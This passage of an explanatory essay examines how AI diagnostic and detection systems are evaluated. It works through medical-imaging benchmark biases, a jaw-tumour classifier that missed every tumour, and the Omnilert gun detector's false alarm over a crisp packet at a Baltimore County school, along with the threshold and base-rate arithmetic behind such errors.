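The hospital results with images also suggest that memorisation is not the whole explanation, because the commercial models did better on the rare diseases even though the hospital had not published those cases. Some rare diseases may have a distinctive appearance that a model can learn from other patients' scans. With only 31 cases, this evidence is suggestive at best.

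Language is a less likely cause. Wu and colleagues translated the hospital histories from Chinese into English and reran the history-only test. All ten models scored lower, including those trained mainly on English, and o3's score fell from 0.59 to 0.40. However, the translation may have lost some medical detail.

A direct test would compare a model's scores on teaching cases published before its training data ended with its scores on similar cases published afterwards. If the model had memorised the older cases, it should score lower on the newer ones. Rewording the patient histories would also help, since this should have little effect on a model that works out the diagnosis.

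### Who picks the images

In both RadLE and RadM-Bench, radiologists chose the images. This makes the task easier, as Borji's boxes did for household objects. A CT or MRI scan consists of many slices, most of which may look normal, and picking out the ones that show the disease is part of the diagnosis.

Wu and colleagues measured the effect of selecting images by turning each hospital scan into a video, with a median of 163 frames per case. All eight models that could process the video at its full rate scored lower than they had with the selected images. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.79 to 0.54 and o3 from 0.79 to 0.72. Part of the drop may come from the video format, which loses some detail and does not let a model scroll or adjust the contrast as a radiologist would. Still, a hospital that judged these models on selected images would overestimate how well they read whole scans, which is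 a form of showcase bias.

### Ten jaw tumours

A study in *BMC Oral Health* gives a simpler example of a misleading score. *AI Failed to Detect Jaw Tumors in Radiographs* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the researchers trained two networks on wide dental X-rays to distinguish abscesses, cysts and tumours of the jaw. Laboratory tests on tissue had confirmed each diagnosis. One network classified the X-ray, and the other marked where the problem was and named it.

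The classifier reached 96.4% accuracy on its training pictures and 71.1% on 90 new ones. Yesil reports the results for each disease as percentages, which fit a test set of 40 abscesses, 40 cysts and 10 tumours. The table shows the numbers of cases calculated from these percentages.

| Disease | Test cases | Classifier correct | Second network found it | Second network named it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
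| Abscess | 40 | 35 | 26 | 20 |
| Cyst | 40 | 29 | 15 | 13 |
| Tumour | 10 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| All | 90 | 64 | 47 | 36 |

The classifier got 64 of 90 cases right (71.1%) without recognising a single tumour. If it had classified every abscess and cyst correctly but still missed every tumour, its accuracy would have been 88.9%. The rarer tumours are, the less missing them lowers accuracy. If tumours made up 1% of cases instead of 11%, the same performance on each disease would give an accuracy of about 79%.

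Recall is the share of cases of a disease that a model identifies correctly. The average recall over the three diseases is the balanced accuracy:

(87.5% + 72.5% + 0%) / 3 = 53.3%.

The balanced accuracy of 53.3% is a better warning than 71.1%, but it doesn't reveal the zero recall either, because a model with 53.3% recall on every disease would have the same balanced accuracy. The failure is visible only when recall is reported separately for each disease.

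Ten tumours are too few to show that the classifier could never recognise one. If its true recall were 30%, it would miss all ten about 3% of the time (0.7 to the power of 10). Its recall on tumours is therefore probably below 30%, and even 30% would be unacceptable.

In Yesil's figures, the second network found six of the ten tumours and named three correctly, about the same rate as for cysts. These figures do not support his claim that the whole system missed every tumour, or his argument that the fault must lie in the data because both networks failed on the same disease. The classifier recognised no tumours, but someone choosing by overall accuracy would prefer it, at 71% against 40% for the second network.

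A shortage of tumour images is still a likely cause of the classifier's failure. *Segmentation-Based Multi-Class Detection and Radiographic Charting of Periodontal and Restorative Conditions* describes a similar pattern in another dental model, whose errors on rare conditions were mostly missed cases. But *Artificial intelligence for the detection and diagnosis of oral and maxillofacial lesions* points out that jaw tumours can also look like cysts on a scan, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure comes from tumours being rare and how much from this resemblance. Correcting for class frequency might recover some of the cases if "tumour" was often the classifier's close second choice, but if it was a distant third, the classifier probably needs more tumour images.

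Some specially trained systems do much better on a narrower question. L'Unione Sarda's *IA per la diagnosi precoce dei tumori del cavo orale* reports that a system based on Gemini 2.5 Pro was 97.1% accurate at telling malignant from benign mouth lesions in 350 patients. The system used images of the lining of the mouth rather than scans, and it had to choose between two answers rather than name any possible disease. That accuracy implies about ten errors, but the news report doesn't give the number of missed cancers.

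A hospital can work out in advance how many rare cases a test needs. If a system misses 5% of tumours, it has about a 5% chance of detecting 59 in a row (0.95 to the power of 59). To be reasonably confident that the miss rate is below 5%, a hospital would need to test the system on about 59 tumours and have it detect them all. A test set with the jaw study's proportions would need about 530 patients to include that many tumours. If tumours made up 1% of cases, it would need about 5,900. It is more practical to collect confirmed tumours from several hospitals and report the result for them separately.

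## A bag of crisps taken for a gun at a Maryland school

On 20 October 2025, a security system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, reported a gun when a student was holding a bag of crisps. This was the opposite of the jaw classifier's mistake, which was to miss every rare tumour. The system, Gun Detect, is made by the Virginia company Omnilert and searches footage from ordinary security cameras for objects that look like firearms. The county introduced it in 2023 and had it in all 165 of its schools by spring 2024.

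### From the alert to the arrival of police

Taki Allen, then 16, was waiting with three friends for a ride home from football practice. He had been eating Doritos. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), except the dispatch time, which comes from a lawsuit the four students filed in November 2026, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

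| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 | Omnilert's alert reaches school and police staff |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police officer review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | Police dispatch officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

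According to the lawsuit, at least six police cars came, and many of the officers had their guns out. They made all four students kneel, handcuffed them and searched them, but found no gun.

CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* puts the cancellation after the search. The district's timeline and the students' lawyers put it before the principal's call, so CBS probably got the order wrong.

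### How a cancelled alert reached the police

Under the district's rules, its Department of School Safety decides whether an alert is valid and calls the police if it is. Principals get the same notifications, but only to keep them informed. The district's spokesperson at first said the principal had followed protocol. She later clarified that administrators should deal directly with the central security staff, as The Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* reports.

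Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education published its findings that November, and The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reported them in detail. Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make someone overlook the text saying the alert had been cancelled. The principal told investigators that she noticed this text only after she had tried to reach safety staff and spoken to the police.

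The students' lawyer gives a different account in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, saying that the principal overrode the cancellation. A court may have to decide what she knew, but on either account people could still pass on a cancelled alert as if it were live.

The report that police responded to also left out the doubt about the picture. Omnilert's software had produced a probability, and three officials had then decided that there was no gun, but the officers drove to the school in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". According to the lawsuit, they had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns.

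Without this failure of communication, three officials would have spent about two minutes on the recognition error. The inspector general's recommendations deal mainly with communication. They include reviewing how many people receive alerts, having everyone use Omnilert's app so that they all see alerts in the same format, and training staff twice a year. The district accepted them and said it had already retrained administrators and police, but none of these measures makes the software less likely to flag a bag of crisps.

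### What made the bag look like a gun

Both the software and a person misread the image before Omnilert sent the alert. According to the lawsuit, the software gave a 90% probability that a firearm was present. Omnilert's monitoring staff then looked at the image and approved it.

Omnilert's spokesman blamed the lighting, the bag's colouring and the way Allen was holding it. He said the image still looks like a gun to most people, even when they know it isn't one. Police showed the image to Allen, who said it looked like a bag of chips. The company would not release the picture, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders can't judge who is right.

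The inspector general gave more weight to Allen's hand, saying the software reacted to its movement, position and angle, and to an object that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers near his hip or pocket. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) adds that the object's reflectiveness played a part. Allen had put the empty bag in his pocket when he finished eating, so the camera may have caught him putting it away.

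It is unclear how anyone established that the hand mattered more than the bag, because a detector's score doesn't include a reason. A good check would be to rerun the software on the same frames with the bag erased, and then with the hand in another position, but the news accounts of the investigation mention no such test. Posture is still a plausible cause, because Omnilert has advertised that its system recognises both a gun and "the physical behavior consistent with gun violence".

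*A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* (Jacobs) reports a similar false alarm, in which a rival system, ZeroEyes, mistook a student's clarinet for a firearm. Analysts at ZeroEyes are supposed to confirm each detection, but the school still went into lockdown. The principal later asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, which suggests that the student had been holding the clarinet like a rifle.

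Both errors fit the explanation that models depend on their training examples. ZeroEyes trained its software on images of more than 100 types of firearm. Pictures of clarinets held like rifles, or of crisp packets going into pockets, are presumably much rarer in any company's training data. Developers could add past false alarms to the training set with the label "no gun", and Baltimore County has thousands of rejected alerts they could use. But the detector might then miss some real guns held in the same way.

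It is less clear whether the Kenwood picture counts as an unusual instance, since people must be able to read such a picture correctly. The three officials recognised the crisps within two minutes, but Omnilert's reviewer did not. The officials received a short video as well as the still image, and the extra frames may have helped them. If so, the mistake came partly from judging a moving object from a single frame.

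Allen and his three friends are Black, and his grandfather believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software analyzes moving objects and does not use race or gender. But a detector can make more mistakes about one group even if race is not an input, for instance if poor light makes dark hands harder to separate from dark clothes. Comparing false alarms per hour of footage across groups would answer the question better than a description of the software's design.

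### Why a detector gives the unlikely answer

A gun detector flags a picture whenever its score passes a threshold, which can be far below 50%. If it always chose the most likely answer instead, it would hardly ever raise an alarm, because almost no pictures from a school camera contain a gun.

The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If p is the probability of a gun, M the harm from missing one and F the harm from a false alarm, then flagging a picture does less expected harm than ignoring it when

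p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M).

Suppose a false alarm takes a minute of a reviewer's time and a missed gun is 9,999 times worse. The software should then flag anything with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a gun, and nearly all of its flags will be wrong. In its statement on the lawsuit, Omnilert described a similar policy, saying it sends anything that could be a firearm for human review because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome.

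That reasoning applies to showing a picture to a reviewer, but not to sending armed police, because a false alarm could then get a teenager shot. If missing a gun were only four times as bad as such a false alarm, the probability of a gun would have to exceed 20% to justify sending police. At Kenwood, a picture that had passed the low threshold for review led to a police response, which should have required the higher threshold.

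The 90% score could overstate the chance of a gun. Suppose the detector had trained on equal numbers of pictures with and without guns. A score of 90% would then mean that the evidence favoured a gun by 9 to 1. If only one picture in a million from the school's cameras shows a gun, Bayes' rule turns those odds into 9 to 999,999, or about one chance in 111,000. Omnilert may well adjust its scores for this, and the real proportions are unknown. But the score is no more trustworthy than the stated confidence of the chatbots that read scans, unless someone has checked it against alerts from real schools.

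### Four million judgements a day

The scale of the system makes false alarms almost inevitable. Suppose the software judged one picture a minute from each of 7,000 cameras for ten hours a day:

7,000 × 60 × 10 = 4.2 million judgements a day.

If the gun detection system wrongly flagged one harmless picture in a million, it would raise about 4.2 false alarms a day, or 756 over a 180-day school year.

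The table shows what might happen at different thresholds if two visible guns appeared in the county each year. All the rates are illustrative, not measurements of Omnilert's product.

| Threshold | False alarms per million judgements | False alarms per year | Visible guns detected (%) | Alarms that are real (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 7,560 | 95 | 0.03 |
| Medium | 1 | 756 | 85 | 0.2 |
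| High | 0.1 | 76 | 60 | 1.6 |

Even at the high threshold, over 98% of the alarms are false, and the detector misses two guns in five. Overall accuracy is no help in choosing a threshold, because software that never flagged anything would be over 99.9999% accurate.

Frequent false alarms also give people more chances to mishandle one. With 756 false alarms a year, police would respond to a harmless object about once every 16 months if staff wrongly passed on one cancelled alert in 1,000.

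One picture a minute is a simplification. Omnilert says its software can process up to 30 frames a second. At 15 frames a second, 7,000 cameras would produce about 3.8 billion frames in ten hours, but neighbouring frames are almost identical, so they are not separate chances of an error. Counting false alarms per camera avoids this problem. The students' lawyer says the county gets 12 false positives a day, and the inspector general counted 9,500 cameras, more than the district's own figure of over 7,000. By those figures, each camera raises a false alarm about once every 790 days on average.

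A month-long trial on one camera would therefore look excellent, with about a 4% chance of a false alarm, while the county as a whole would have about 360 false alarms in the same month. This is showcase bias even though nobody has carefully chosen the pictures, because the trial is too small to be likely to include a rare mistake. Omnilert has also offered an online demonstration in which visitors hold a real or toy gun up to their own webcam. That tests whether the software detects a gun close to a camera, which is probably the easiest case.

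### The county's own figures

According to Matthews, the inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the school system between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required notifying the police. If both percentages apply to the same period, about 400 of every 10,000 flags reached the schools, and fewer than four required notifying the police.

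The lawsuit interprets the second figure as meaning that over 99% of alerts were false positives, and The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* attributes that claim to the inspector general. Matthews points out that the figure doesn't show this. Some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. An alert for a police officer's own pistol would also be correct, even though it wouldn't require a call to the police.

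The true share of false alarms is probably still very high, as we would expect from the arithmetic. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends heavily on how rare guns are, so the same software would have much higher precision at a shooting range. Even with low precision, Omnilert could therefore be right that its software can tell guns from phones and hand tools, if that means nearly every time rather than always.

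Without the monitoring staff, who screened out 96% of alerts, the schools would have received about 25 times as many. The schools pay for this service separately, at $560,000 a year. But reviewers who see mostly harmless objects can still approve a false alert, and the people who receive it may trust it more because it has passed review.

### The gun that the system missed in Nashville

In January 2025, nine months before the Kenwood alert, a 17-year-old shot and killed a student, Josselin Corea Escalante, at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He then killed himself. The school had Omnilert's system, which raised no alarm before the shooting.

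Accounts differ on why the system missed the gun. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* describes the gun as hidden. A student injured in the attack sued Omnilert in May 2026. Matthews reports that the lawsuit alleges the system was running but did not identify the handgun, and that Omnilert had failed to disclose limits related to camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of the weapon. No court has ruled on these allegations.

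If the gun was under the attacker's clothes, the miss was not an image recognition error, because a student with a hidden gun looks the same in a picture as one without. No threshold would have caught the attacker without flagging everyone else too. If the gun was visible but far away or badly lit, it may have been too small or unclear in the image to push the score over the threshold. A lower threshold might have helped then, but it would also have produced more false alerts like the one at Kenwood. Better-placed cameras could reduce both missed guns and false alerts.

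Together, the two incidents therefore can't show that the threshold was too low in Maryland or too high in Tennessee. But they show that a school buying the system to prevent shootings needs to know which guns it can't detect, as well as how often it raises a false alarm.

### What vendors claim and what anyone has tested

In announcing its third-generation system, Omnilert said that the software can identify a weapon in a fraction of a second, that its monitoring staff can verify it in as little as three seconds, and that a response can start two seconds later. It also said that one ordinary graphics card can handle 55 camera streams. The company advertises the system's accuracy too, but a buyer would also need to know what share of visible guns it detects and how many false alarms it raises per camera, both measured in places like the buyer's own.

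The inspector general's figures help measure false alarms but not missed guns, because a missed gun produces no alert to count. No independent test of Omnilert's miss rate appears to be public. Jacobs reports that ZeroEyes has likewise released little data on its accuracy and has had few outside evaluations.

Reports of success are hard to use for the same reason. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a detection system that identified six real firearms in one district. That would be impressive if six guns had passed the cameras, but much less so if 60 had. Baltimore County officials told a councilman that Omnilert had helped prevent bad outcomes in some cases, but the district's public statement gives no details.

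In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Evolv Technologies had misled customers, including schools, about how well its walk-through scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless belongings. Evolv agreed to a settlement that bars it from misrepresenting what its scanners can do and lets some schools cancel their contracts. The scanners use electromagnetic sensors instead of camera images, so the case is evidence about marketing in this business but not about image recognition.

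A district could measure the miss rate itself with replica guns, outside school hours and with the police informed. It could choose the camera, distance, lighting and grip at random, much as ObjectNet did with rooms and angles, so that the test isn't limited to easy views. Staff could also carry phones, umbrellas and crisp packets past the same cameras to find out which objects set off an alarm. A staged test is too small to measure the overall false alarm rate, though. For that, the district would have to run the software on its own cameras for several weeks and send alerts only to reviewers who could not pass them on to the police.
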